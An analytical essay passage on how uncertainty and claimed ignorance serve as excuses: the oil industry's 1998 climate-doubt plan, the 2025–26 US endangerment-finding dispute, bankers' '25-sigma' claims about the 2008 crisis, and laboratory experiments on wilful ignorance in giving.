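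Critics of oil companies have interests too. Supran and Oreskes disclosed in 2023 that they had given expert input to lawsuits against the industry and supported campaigns for investors to sell their oil shares. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for Supran and colleagues' study of Exxon's forecasts. These interests are a reason to check how the researchers chose and coded documents. They matter less for the forecasts, because anyone can compare Exxon's 1982 graph with the temperature record.

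### A plan that measured success in doubt

In December 1997 governments agreed in Kyoto on a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Four months later Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade association, circulated a draft *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998). The team behind it included people from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern and several campaign groups.

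The team thought opponents of the treaty had been wrong to focus on its cost, because this made it easy to portray the United States as putting its own lifestyle first. They thought challenging the science would give the country "a stronger moral position", and a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans" suggested that it would also work. When interviewers told respondents that some scientists thought there was too little evidence of long-term, human-caused change, 58% said they were more likely to oppose the treaty. The survey tested whether doubt would persuade people, not whether it was justified.

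Under the heading "Victory Will Be Achieved When", the team listed its conditions. Average citizens and the media would recognise uncertainties in climate science, and people who promoted the treaty on the basis of existing science would appear out of touch with reality. To track progress, it proposed to count:

- the share of Americans and officials who saw significant uncertainties in climate science
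- the share of news articles that raised questions about it
- radio appearances by scientists who questioned the prevailing view
- teachers and students whom the team's materials had reached.

The draft budget allowed $600,000 for media work, excluding advertising; $300,000 for approaching politicians and schools; and $5 million over at least two years for a new science centre. The team also wanted to recruit and train five independent scientists who had not been prominent in the debate. Someone leaked the draft the same month, according to Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan*.

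The draft is weaker evidence than some accounts imply. The team was still looking for money, and a proposal is not evidence that anyone paid for the campaign or carried it out. Its members may also have believed what they wrote, since they said "most true climate scientists" agreed with them. Running a publicity campaign about science is not dishonest either. Environmental groups ran them too, and the draft quotes one campaigner who was pleased that they had largely settled the scientific issue with the media.

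The team measured its success by how many Americans saw uncertainty in climate science, so its scores could improve only as doubt spread, even about points that scientists had resolved. If it had wanted people to understand the science accurately, it would also have counted those who saw too much uncertainty. The team expected to continue until the treaty was defeated and nobody proposed another, so the end of the campaign depended on politics rather than evidence. It also wrote that nobody knew for sure whether the climate was changing, although Exxon had a representative on the team and Exxon's own scientists had forecast, 16 years earlier, the warming that was by then under way.

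### Why uncertainty need not favour waiting

Raymond claimed that nobody in 2000 could make reasonable predictions about the climate, and that there was therefore no case for "drastic measures". In *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) argue that such uncertainty would strengthen the case for action, because each additional degree of warming does more damage than the one before.

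A simple case shows how this works. Let damage grow with the square of warming, so that a certain 3 degrees costs 3² = 9 units. Now suppose that warming will be either 1.5 or 4.5 degrees, with an even chance of each. The average is still 3 degrees, but the average damage is higher:

(1.5² + 4.5²) / 2 = (2.25 + 20.25) / 2 = 11.25

The severe outcome adds more damage than the mild outcome avoids. The same holds for any damage curve that bends upwards, a result called Jensen's inequality. When damage is the square of warming, average damage equals the square of the average warming plus the variance, which here is 9 + 2.25, so any increase in the variance raises average damage.

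Lewandowsky and colleagues ran the calculation with 10,000 simulated values of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They kept the average at about 3°C and raised the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.5. Average damage rose from 9.27 to 14.83 units, and the chance of more than 5°C of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%. The chance of less than 2°C also rose, from about 1% to 42.5%. Someone who wants to delay action can truthfully quote the 42.5% figure, and an audience that hears only that will conclude that uncertainty is reassuring.

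Uncertainty about sea-level rise also calls for higher sea walls. If the sea will rise by exactly half a metre, raising a wall by half a metre keeps the risk of flooding the same. If half a metre is only the best estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, the wall has to go up by about a metre to keep the risk the same. Lewandowsky and colleagues also point out that delaying emissions cuts is itself an action, because society goes on adding carbon dioxide to the air.

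The argument compares an uncertain future with a certain one that has the same average warming, but finding a flaw in a model can lower that average as well as widen the range. If warming is equally likely to be 1 or 4 degrees, the average damage is 8.5 units, which is less than the original 9. The argument also covers only the damage from warming, so it cannot show that a particular policy is worth its price, especially if the policy's costs are uncertain too.

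Waiting can also be the better choice when it does little harm, brings knowledge and has no irreversible effects. In the earlier example, people faced an even chance of 1.5 or 4.5 degrees. If they can prevent all the damage for 10 units, acting now is better than never acting, which costs 11.25 on average. But if they can first find out which outcome is coming, and the delay does no harm, they will pay the 10 units only in the severe case and accept the 2.25 of damage in the mild one. Their average cost falls to 6.125, so they should wait.

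That advantage shrinks if delay causes irreversible damage. Once delay adds more than 7.75 units of damage in the severe case, the average loss from waiting exceeds 10 and acting at once is better. Waiting also has no advantage if people learn nothing in the meantime. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, so delay locks in some warming. Early action can also lock in a poor choice, for example if a country builds expensive equipment just before something cheaper arrives. Anyone who says "we don't know enough, so we should wait" therefore has to explain what they expect to learn, how soon, and what will become irreversible before then.

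### The US dispute of 2025 and 2026

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) explains that this "endangerment finding" legally obliged the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles under the Clean Air Act. In 2025 the Trump administration set out to repeal the finding, at first relying partly on scientific uncertainty.

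US Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five scientists for a Climate Working Group, whose July 2025 report departed from the scientific consensus by questioning how severe global warming would be (Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*, 2026). The five wrote that natural variability, limited data and flawed models made it hard to attribute climate change to human emissions. They also wrote that climate models offered little guidance because the models' estimates of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8°C to 5.7°C.

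The models' estimates of warming do differ widely, but this is no reason for complacency, because uncertainty can increase the expected damage. If damage grows with the square of warming, an even chance of 1.8°C or 5.7°C gives an expected damage of about 17.9 units, compared with about 14.1 if warming is certain to be 3.75°C, the midpoint. Scientists also have evidence besides the models, and in 2021 the IPCC used measured warming and records of ancient climates to narrow the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C.

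More than 85 climate scientists published a detailed rebuttal in September 2025, accusing the working group of selecting and misrepresenting evidence. The same month, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate, that the evidence had since grown stronger, and that researchers had resolved much of what was uncertain in 2009. But *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), written by a blogger who supports the working group and favours the repeal, describes the group's members as among the top people in their field.

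On 30 January 2026 William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, declared that the Climate Working Group had been subject to a law on the openness of federal advisory committees. Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports that he found the Energy Department had acted unlawfully in setting up the group. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the openness law, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. His judgment did not settle whether the group's science was sound.

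Two weeks later the EPA repealed the endangerment finding without using the argument from uncertainty. It had cited the working group's report in its proposal but removed those citations from the final rule (Pillion, 2026, *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal*). The agency said in a footnote that it would not rely on the group or its report because of concerns that commenters had raised (E&E News, *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*). It argued mainly that Congress had never given it the power to regulate vehicles in response to global climate change (EPA, 2026, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*). The administrator still had "concerns" about the science behind the 2009 finding but made no new finding about it.

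The agency also argued that regulating vehicles was futile. It said, based on climate modelling, that even if every vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases, the effect on global temperature and sea level would be too small to distinguish from measurement error. The government had earlier published a report on how little could be learned from climate models, yet it now relied on them for a confident prediction. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a small cut in emissions has a small effect whether the climate is very sensitive or only slightly so. But the futility argument is about how much one country's vehicles affect the climate, and it would be just as strong if scientists knew the future climate exactly.

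States, cities and campaign groups challenged the repeal in court. In a July 2026 motion, which Menton quotes, many of them complained that the EPA had replaced the analysis behind its futility argument after the public had commented on the proposal. The case was still pending on 19 November (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, 2026). The agency also repealed the 2024 carbon limits for power plants in September, and opponents have challenged that decision too (Jones, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*, 2026).

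The US Supreme Court has taken up a case in which communities in Colorado want oil companies, including ExxonMobil, to pay for climate damage under state law. The justices have to decide whether federal law blocks such claims. If it does, the Colorado courts will not rule on what the companies knew.

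## Banks and the "black swan" of 2007 and 2008

Cigarette makers and oil companies profited from products whose dangers they disputed, and other people bore most of the harm. Banks lost billions of dollars of their own in the crisis of 2007 and 2008, so it is easier to believe that they did not foresee it. But many bankers also described their losses as so improbable that no reasonable firm would have prepared for them.

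In August 2007 David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, announced that the bank's flagship hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. He said the bank had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation, or "sigma", measures how far results usually stray from their average, so a 25-sigma move sounds like extraordinary bad luck. The fund traded shares rather than mortgages, but bankers soon used the same kind of language about the wider crisis.

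### How rare is a 25-sigma day?

Commentators at the time said that such a day should happen once in 100,000 years. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated the figure properly, using the normal curve, the bell-shaped distribution that many risk models assume. Under that curve, a loss at least two standard deviations worse than average (a 2-sigma loss) should occur on one trading day in 44. A 5-sigma loss should occur once in about 14,000 years, and a 7-sigma loss once in about 3 billion years.

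Dowd and colleagues had to write their own program to calculate the chance of a 25-sigma loss, because their software failed for losses this extreme. They put the chance on any one day at about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸. With 250 trading days a year, that means one such day every 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, which is about as likely as winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. They asked whether investors would rather trust their money to people who were incredibly unlucky or "just plain incompetent".

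Market losses have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than the normal curve implies. Goldman's defenders could raise this point, but Dowd and colleagues dismissed it in a footnote as "true but irrelevant". They wrote that even if fat tails moved the decimal point a hundred places, it would make no practical difference, and they invited anyone who disagreed to do the calculation.

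The calculation goes against them. A standard fat-tailed alternative is the Student t distribution, which has a setting called the degrees of freedom. The lower the setting, the fatter the tails. With three degrees of freedom, a common choice for share prices, and a scale that makes the standard deviation equal to one, the chance of a loss of more than k standard deviations is:

(1/π) × [arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)]

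For k = 25, this gives (0.0399787 − 0.0399361)/π ≈ 0.0000136, or one trading day in about 74,000, which is roughly once in 295 years. Fat tails therefore raise the probability by about 132 orders of magnitude. If 300 funds each faced that chance independently, one of them would have a 25-sigma day about once a year.

The answer also depends heavily on which fat-tailed distribution one picks, and on whether the bank had estimated the standard deviation correctly:

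| Assumption about daily losses | Average wait for a "25-sigma" day |
|---|---|
| Normal curve | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |
| Student t, four degrees of freedom | about 2,100 years |
| Student t, three degrees of freedom | about 295 years |
| Normal curve, but the true standard deviation is ten times the bank's estimate | about eight months |

Viniar spoke of several 25-sigma days in a row, and Dowd and colleagues have a point about that. Under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, two consecutive 25-sigma days should happen only once in about 22 million years if the days are independent. But they are not independent in financial markets, where turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. A bank that estimates its standard deviation in a calm period will see a run of "impossible" days once the market changes. According to a commentary published by Project Syndicate, traders in 2004 to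 2006 relied on volatility estimates that went back a few years, or at most a few decades, and so covered an unusually quiet period.

The 25-sigma figure therefore measures the error in Goldman's model and is almost no evidence of how rare the event was. Viniar partly conceded this when he said the experience "makes you reassess how big the extreme moves can be". He had described the losses in the units of the bank's own model and did not say that nobody could have known.

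### The "10 sigma" defence of 1998

Bankers had heard this excuse in 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, collapsed after Russia defaulted on its debts. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, recalls that at least two partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event and argued that this cleared them of incompetence.

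Taleb answers them with Bayes' rule. He considers only two possibilities, a normal curve and a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails. The chance of a 10-sigma loss is 1 in 1.31 × 10²³ under the normal curve and 1 in 203 under the t distribution. The loss is therefore about 6 × 10²⁰ times as likely under the t distribution. Someone who was 99.9999% sure of the normal curve before the loss should afterwards put the chance that it is correct at about 2 in 10¹⁵. Taleb compares this to measuring a table with a ruler you cannot trust, where you learn more about the ruler than about the table if the result is bizarre.

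The partners' own figure was thus strong evidence that their model was wrong. It is weaker evidence for Taleb's alternative, because he compared only two distributions, and a normal curve whose standard deviation had suddenly grown might also explain the loss. His fat-tailed distribution has no finite standard deviation, so "10 sigma" there means ten units of its scale. But the general lesson does not depend on his choice of distribution. *On the Estimation and Use of Statistical Modelling in Information Retrieval* (2019) cites another calculation, in which LTCM's loss would be expected once in 800 trillion years under a normal curve and once in eight years under a fat-tailed one.

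By 2007 it was known that the normal curve understates the probability of extreme market moves. The stock market crash of October 1987 had a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ under that curve. *Theory of Financial Risk*, a text from 1999, warned that the curve generally holds only near the centre of a distribution, and that a 10-sigma move under it "never happens". A risk manager who had read this could not have predicted the date of the next crisis, but could have told the bank to borrow less. Some of the largest investment banks instead held up to $40 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a fall of less than 3% in the value of their assets could ruin them.

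In the 2010 edition of *The Black Swan*, Taleb wrote that the 2008 crisis was not a black swan, and compared it to the eventual crash of a plane with an incompetent pilot. In his 2020 book, he reserves the term "grey swan" for a rare, damaging event that is consistent with a fat-tailed model. Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer, so a banker could still truthfully call 2008 one, but only by admitting that the bank had relied on a thin-tailed model.

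The Project Syndicate commentary makes a similar point about house prices. Many Americans believed before 2006 that house prices never fell, because they had not fallen in living memory. Anyone who looked at other countries, or at the United States before the 1940s, would have found plenty of examples of falling prices.

### The official inquiry and its dissenters

House prices in twenty large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks had bundled home loans into securities, which gave investors a share of the borrowers' repayments. Many of these loans were "subprime", meaning the borrowers had weak credit. When borrowers stopped paying, losses spread through firms that had borrowed heavily to hold the securities, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

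The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which Congress set up to investigate the causes of the crisis, concluded that it had been avoidable and rejected "the refrain that no one could have seen this coming". The commission pointed to rapid growth in risky lending and unregulated trading, a steep rise in household debt, and widespread reports of predatory lenders. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could have set stricter standards for mortgages but did not.

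These signs were public, but the commissioners chose them after the crisis, so hindsight bias may have affected their choice. House prices and debts can also rise together for years without a collapse.

Evidence from inside the firms is harder to dismiss. In September 2004, executives at Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, recognised that many of its loans could have "catastrophic consequences", but the company kept making them. Banks that bought loans to bundle into securities checked samples and learned that a significant share fell short of the lenders' own standards. They sold the securities without telling investors what they had found. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote that institutions traded mortgage securities that they "never examined, did not care to examine, or knew to be defective". Trading securities known to be defective is a case of concealed knowledge, and not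 caring to examine them comes close to wilful ignorance.

Most of this knowledge, though, was about the quality of particular loans. A banker could know that a loan was bad without expecting a national crash, because a borrower who cannot pay can still sell or refinance while house prices are rising. Bankers who knew the loans were bad and sold them as sound were dishonest, even if they did not foresee the crisis.

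The Commission also found that some senior executives really were ignorant of what their firms held. Citigroup's chief executive told it that a $40 billion holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". Senior managers at the insurer AIG did not know the terms of the contracts that nearly destroyed it. The executives at both firms may have been truthful in saying they did not know, but they were responsible for finding out.

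Government officials seem to have been sincerely mistaken. In the summer of 2007, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke assured the public that the trouble in subprime mortgages would be contained. Noahpinion's *Why can't economists predict financial crises?* describes records of the Federal Reserve's meetings that year, which show that he and his colleagues privately expected a soft landing too. Tobacco companies, by contrast, told the public things that their internal papers contradicted.

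Four of the ten commissioners, all Republican appointees, dissented from the report. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas objected that the majority had treated nearly everything that went wrong as a cause. They thought the majority had put too much weight on lax American regulation, since European countries with different rules also had housing bubbles and failing banks. Peter Wallison, in a separate dissent, blamed government policies for encouraging risky lending. He also argued that the market was unprepared because information about the number of risky mortgages was poor.

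The majority answered the argument about housing policy with data. Among borrowers with similar credit scores, those whose loans went through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, were far less likely to fall seriously behind than those whose loans other firms had bundled. But Wallison's point about information gives the banks a partial excuse, because an analyst cannot easily judge the danger from loans that nobody has counted properly. The commission's split is also a reason for some caution about calling the crisis "avoidable". Ten commissioners who could subpoena documents did not agree on its causes two years afterward, so a risk manager in 2006 would have had difficulty foreseeing it.

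### Economists who gave warning

In March 2008 Robert Rubin, a senior figure at Citigroup and former US Treasury secretary, said that "few, if any people anticipated" the kind of meltdown then under way. That December Glenn Stevens, the governor of Australia's central bank, said that he did not know anyone who had predicted the course of events. In *No One Saw This Coming*, Bezemer (2009) searched for people who had predicted the crisis.

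With enough forecasters, someone is always predicting a crash, so Bezemer set four conditions to exclude lucky guesses. Each forecaster had to have explained their reasoning, predicted that a fall in property prices would lead to a recession, published the forecast themselves, and given some idea of the timing. Twelve people met all four.

Some of their forecasts were impressive. In 2005 Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, wrote that American house prices were likely to fall by at least 30% after inflation over three years. In 2006 he wrote that this would be enough to cause a recession. That same year Robert Shiller of Yale warned of rising defaults, "serious trouble in financial markets" and a possible recession. Fred Harrison, a British commentator, predicted in 2005 that the property market would turn at the end of 2007 or early in 2008.

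Others on the list are less persuasive. Kurt Richebächer, who wrote an investment newsletter, said in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future". Investors who acted on this at once would have missed five years of rising prices. Stephen Keen wrote in 2006 that Australia might already be in recession, but it was not, and it avoided one in 2008 as well.

Bezemer argues that the twelve were not merely lucky, because lucky guessers would have little theory in common. He finds that they shared a concern with debt. They kept track of what households and firms owed as well as what they owned, whereas most official forecasters used models that left this out. The Levy Economics Institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming* cites the institute's own forecast from April 2007 that growth in output would slow "almost to zero sometime between now and 2008".

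Bezemer chose his forecasters after the crisis, which weakens this argument. To find out whether attention to debt gives reliable warnings, he would also have to count the people who reasoned the same way and predicted crises that never came. The list still refutes the claim that nobody saw a housing-led recession coming, and several of the twelve had explained their reasoning in detail. It is weaker evidence that anyone foresaw the near-collapse of the banking system, which most of the forecasts do not mention.

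According to the Levy Economics Institute, policymakers replied to such warnings that nobody can easily identify a bubble or reliably anticipate its effects, and they resisted putting debts into their models on that ground. They made this claim of unknowability before the crisis, and it discouraged the research that might have tested it. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *macroeconomics predicted the wrong crisis* recalls that many economists were worried about the "China problem", the financial imbalance between China and the United States. Their failure to foresee the crisis that did happen could have been sincere, because they were looking hard for a different one.

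### The homes that mortgage managers bought

Bankers who expected a crash had a strong reason to protect their own money, whatever they told customers. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used this incentive in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* to test what people in the mortgage business believed. They sampled 400 managers from the registration list for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. The managers issued or invested in mortgage securities, and most were below the top rank, such as vice presidents and managing directors.

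They used public property records to trace every home that these managers bought or sold between 2000 and 2010. They did the same for 400 analysts who studied large companies outside housebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts were a useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and also had rising incomes, but less reason to know about mortgages.

If the mortgage managers had expected a crash, they should have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying more. They did neither. The table shows what happened in 2005, near the top of the market:

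| Per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Mortgage managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

After adjusting for age and the number of homes people already owned, Cheng and colleagues found a statistically significant gap in home purchases between managers and analysts, but not between managers and lawyers. The managers were especially keen to buy in Southern California, where the bubble was much larger than in New York.

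The managers also lost money by trading homes. Cheng and colleagues compared the results of each person's purchases and sales with the results of keeping the homes they owned in 2000. By the end of 2010, the managers had done 2.7 percentage points worse on this measure than the analysts. Those who sold mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than those who bought them, although critics most often accuse the sellers of having known the truth.

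Cheng and colleagues found little evidence that the managers expected a crash but bought anyway because they wanted a nicer house and could afford the loss. Relative to their incomes, the managers' homes were no cheaper than those the other groups bought. In 2007 and 2008 the managers were also quicker to sell homes they had bought during the boom, often after losing their jobs. They seem to have expected their high pay to continue.

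This is good evidence of sincerity because it does not depend on what the managers said. It has limits, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They could not see whether managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housebuilders' shares. The managers were also not subprime borrowers, so their homes are evidence of what they thought about house prices in general, not about the loans they were selling. The results are averages, which could conceal a few people among the 400 who knew better. The sample did not include chief executives.

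The study therefore does not contradict the Commission's evidence that banks knowingly sold defective loans. The simplest account that fits both is that many people in the business knew the loans were poor but believed rising prices would cover the losses.

The home purchases also do not show that nobody could have known. In an early draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, marked as preliminary, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also looked at lawyers who specialised in property. These lawyers did better in their own home transactions than the mortgage managers did. They may have had better local knowledge or luck, but it is also possible that outsiders with some expertise could judge the market more clearly than the people who made their living from it.

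### Ignorance as an asset

Davies and McGoey (2012), in *Rationalities of ignorance*, argue that ignorance, which economists usually treat as a disadvantage that people try to reduce, was also something people nurtured and exploited in the financial crisis. They describe it as, in turn, "an albatross, a commodity and an institutional alibi" for financiers and for the scholars who studied them.

The sociologist Linsey McGoey writes in openDemocracy's *The power of ignorance and the problem of abundance* that, before the crash, silence about the risks let people keep making money from complex securities after the danger had become widely evident. After the crash, the same silence helped them argue that the risks had been impossible to detect. Ignorance also gave the banks bargaining power during the crisis. Governments were afraid to let them fail because nobody knew how much each bank stood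 to lose or which other firms would fail with it.

In September 2008, government officials could not get a reliable answer about what would happen if a large bank collapsed, partly because the banks had built up obligations that outsiders could not see. The uncertainty was real, but the banks still gained from it, and showing that it was sincere would not have excused the firms that had created it.

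McGoey's account shows that ignorance was useful, but people can benefit from ignorance without having cultivated it. The home purchases are a problem for the strongest version of her argument, because the mortgage managers' ignorance cost them their own savings. But a bank's interests can differ from its employees'. The Commission found that pay in the industry rewarded quick deals without proper regard for later losses. A manager who stopped to investigate a batch of loans would have lost the firm business that year, and perhaps lost a bonus, even if the investigation would have saved the firm money in the end. When nobody gains by investigating, a firm can stay ignorant even if few of its employees decide to.

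Pay may also have influenced what the managers believed. Economists have suggested that wishful thinking spread through financial firms during the boom, and experiments have shown that people often avoid facts they do not want to learn. Cheng and colleagues say their tests cannot distinguish between the possible reasons the managers missed the bubble. The managers who bought second homes in 2005 evidently expected prices to hold up, but property records cannot show whether they would have expected this if their incomes had not depended on it.

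## Laboratory experiments on uncertainty as an excuse

Property records could not show whether the mortgage managers' pay had shaped their beliefs about house prices. Researchers can test this kind of question in a laboratory by changing what people gain from not knowing something while keeping the facts the same. The participants are mostly students and online workers playing for small sums.

The experiments cover two behaviours that are easy to confuse. Some people avoid free information, which is wilful ignorance on a small scale. Others have all the available information but give the remaining uncertainty more weight when it favours them.

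### A free button that many people did not press

In the best-known experiment on avoiding information, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, asked participants to choose between two options, A and B. The choice fixed a payment for the chooser and another for a second participant, who had no say. A always paid the chooser $6 and B always paid $5. The second person's payment depended on which of two equally likely versions of the game was in force:

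| Option | Conflicting version | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| A | chooser $6, other person $1 | chooser $6, other person $5 |
| B | chooser $5, other person $5 | chooser $5, other person $1 |

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports that when one group played the conflicting version with every payment visible, 74% gave up a dollar by choosing B. Another group saw only their own payments, but before choosing they could click a button to reveal the other person's payments at no cost. Among those in this second group who were playing the conflicting version, 37% chose B. About half of them had not clicked, and all of those chose A. By subtraction, roughly a quarter of those who clicked chose A, about the same share as in the group that saw every payment.

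The harm comes from not looking rather than from then choosing A, because someone who hasn't looked can expect either option to pay the other person $3 on average. Someone who clicks and then always picks the option that pays the other person $5 earns $5.50 on average. Someone who takes A without looking earns $6 and leaves the other person with an average of $3. Not clicking therefore earns a person an extra 50 cents on average and costs the other person $2. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair in the open version mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

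The result has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed it with a double-blind design in a comment with the same main title. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined 56 experimental comparisons, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. They found that 40% of participants avoided easily obtained information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when everyone received it. The original experiment's 37-point drop was therefore unusually large, but the share of people who stayed ignorant, 44%, was typical.

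*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviewed 14 published articles that used the original game and found that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%. Fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to state actively whether they wanted to know, and fewer still when the information appeared unless they declined it. In one study, putting the decision to look and the decision about money on separate screens reduced ignorance substantially. Some experimenters have found no effect at all, including in a Norwegian sample and in games built on trust.

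### How much of the ignorance is an excuse?

People who never click to reveal the other person's payments may simply be inattentive. A is the only sensible choice while those payments are hidden, so anyone who fails to click, for any reason, will look selfish. Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tried to separate the motives by having the same 878 people make several kinds of choice over ten days.

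In one choice, participants divided money between themselves and a charity, as in the original game, and 23% left the information hidden. In another, they divided it between two charities, where one option was fairer and the other gave more in total. Here 20% left the information hidden, although they had nothing to gain and so had no use for an excuse for selfishness. In a third, one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other, so there was no dilemma to avoid, but 13% still did not look.

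The researchers then examined who had stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake. About 21% of the choices to stay ignorant fitted the pattern of a strategic excuse, because they came from people who ignored the information only in that situation, took the money when they did, and had been generous when all the payments were visible. About 33% came from people who ignored the information in all three situations, which suggests inattention. Another 19% came from people who ignored it whenever there was a difficult trade-off. Roughly 18% came from people who took the money whether or not they knew the consequences, and so needed no excuse.

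These shares are approximate, because tho Pesch and colleagues inferred motives from patterns of choice and less generous participants were more likely to drop out. Other evidence suggests a larger role for excuses. The British Psychological Society's digest of the meta-analysis describes two studies that offered people the information only after they had shown how altruistic they were, when ignorance could no longer protect their image. In these studies, 80% were willing to have it. If 40% usually avoid the information and only 20% still avoid it once the excuse is gone, about half of the ignorance is an excuse, although this compares different groups of people.

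On either estimate, much of the ignorance that benefits someone is not chosen for that benefit. The manufacturer that never tested its solvent may have feared the result, or it may simply not have thought to test it.

### Risk as a reason not to give

Donors can't easily find out whether their money will do any good, and people give less when a donation is more likely to be wasted. They may have a good reason, since a gift that might achieve nothing is worth less than one that will certainly help. They may also dislike risk. Exley designed an experiment with 100 Stanford undergraduates to test whether some people use this risk as an excuse to give less.

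Exley first found the donation to the American Red Cross that each student valued as much as $10 in cash, which averaged $17.30. Each student then valued a series of lottery tickets. Some tickets gave the student a chance at $10, and others gave the Red Cross a chance at the equivalent donation. To measure what a ticket was worth to a student, Exley offered a rising series of guaranteed payments in its place and noted the amount at which the student switched from the ticket to the payment.

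The certain payment sometimes went to the same party as the ticket's payout and sometimes to the other party. For example, a student might value a $16 donation as much as $10 in cash, and have a ticket that gives the Red Cross $16 with a probability of 95% and nothing otherwise. When the alternative was a certain donation to the Red Cross, the 5% risk lowered the ticket's average value by 8%, so the student would swap it for a certain donation of about $14.70. When the alternative was cash for the student, the same risk lowered the ticket's average value by 32%, so the student would swap it for about $6.80 in cash.

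The comparison with a certain donation is the control. The student's own money is not at stake there, so nobody needs an excuse, and the 8% reduction measures how much people dislike that risk on the charity's behalf. Ordinary dislike of risk alone would have produced the same 8% reduction when the alternative was cash for the student. The reduction was 32%, and the additional 24 percentage points appeared only when students stood to gain from taking the risk seriously.

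The students' valuations of their own tickets are stronger evidence, because distrust of the Red Cross could not explain why they became more tolerant of risk to their own money. A 50% risk of getting nothing lowered the value of their own ticket by about 50% when the alternative was cash for themselves, but by only 40% when the alternative was a donation. The students were more or less wary of risk depending on which favoured them.

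Exley left 42 students out of the main analysis because they would not give up $10 even for a $30 donation, so their equivalent sum could not be found. Among the 57 who remained after one more exclusion, 65% shifted their valuations in a self-serving direction on average. The pattern also appeared in a smaller study in which the money went to another participant instead of a charity. At the end of the main experiment, the students played a version of the button game, and those who used ignorance as an excuse there were also more likely to use the charity's risk as an excuse.

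### When nobody can state the odds

The students knew the exact probabilities, whereas people who call a danger unknowable usually say that nobody can give a probability. Ambiguity like that in Ellsberg's urns might provide a better excuse, because people can believe whatever suits them.

*Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Garcia, Massoni and Villeval, 2019) describes a 2010 experiment by Emily Haisley and Roberto Weber on uncertainty as an excuse. Participants chose between two ways of dividing money, and a lottery determined what the other person received. Participants who did not know the lottery's odds were less generous than those who did. Afterwards, they also gave less accurate estimates of what the lottery had been worth to the other person.

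Garcia and colleagues saw two problems with this evidence. People might give less under ambiguity because they dislike it, not because it gives them an excuse. And because participants made their estimates after choosing, they might have adjusted their memories to justify their choices. To avoid both problems, the researchers repeated Exley's method in France with 200 people, most of them students, who each picked a favourite charity from a list of three. Some tickets had a known 50% chance of paying. For others, participants knew only that the chance was between 25% and 75%, or knew nothing about it.

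The table gives the average value of each ticket as a percentage of its value if it were certain to pay. It covers the 107 people who were consistent in the first task and willing to give up €10 for some donation of up to €30.

| Ticket and alternative | Known 50% chance | Unknown chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket for oneself, or certain money for oneself | 49% | 43% |
| Ticket for oneself, or a certain donation | 67% | 64% |
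| Ticket for the charity, or a certain donation | 47% | 42% |
| Ticket for the charity, or certain money for oneself | 44% | 41% |

Unknown odds made every ticket less attractive but did not make the excuse stronger. When the alternative was a donation, people valued their own tickets about 17 points more highly if they knew the odds and about 21 points more if they did not. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant in the full sample.

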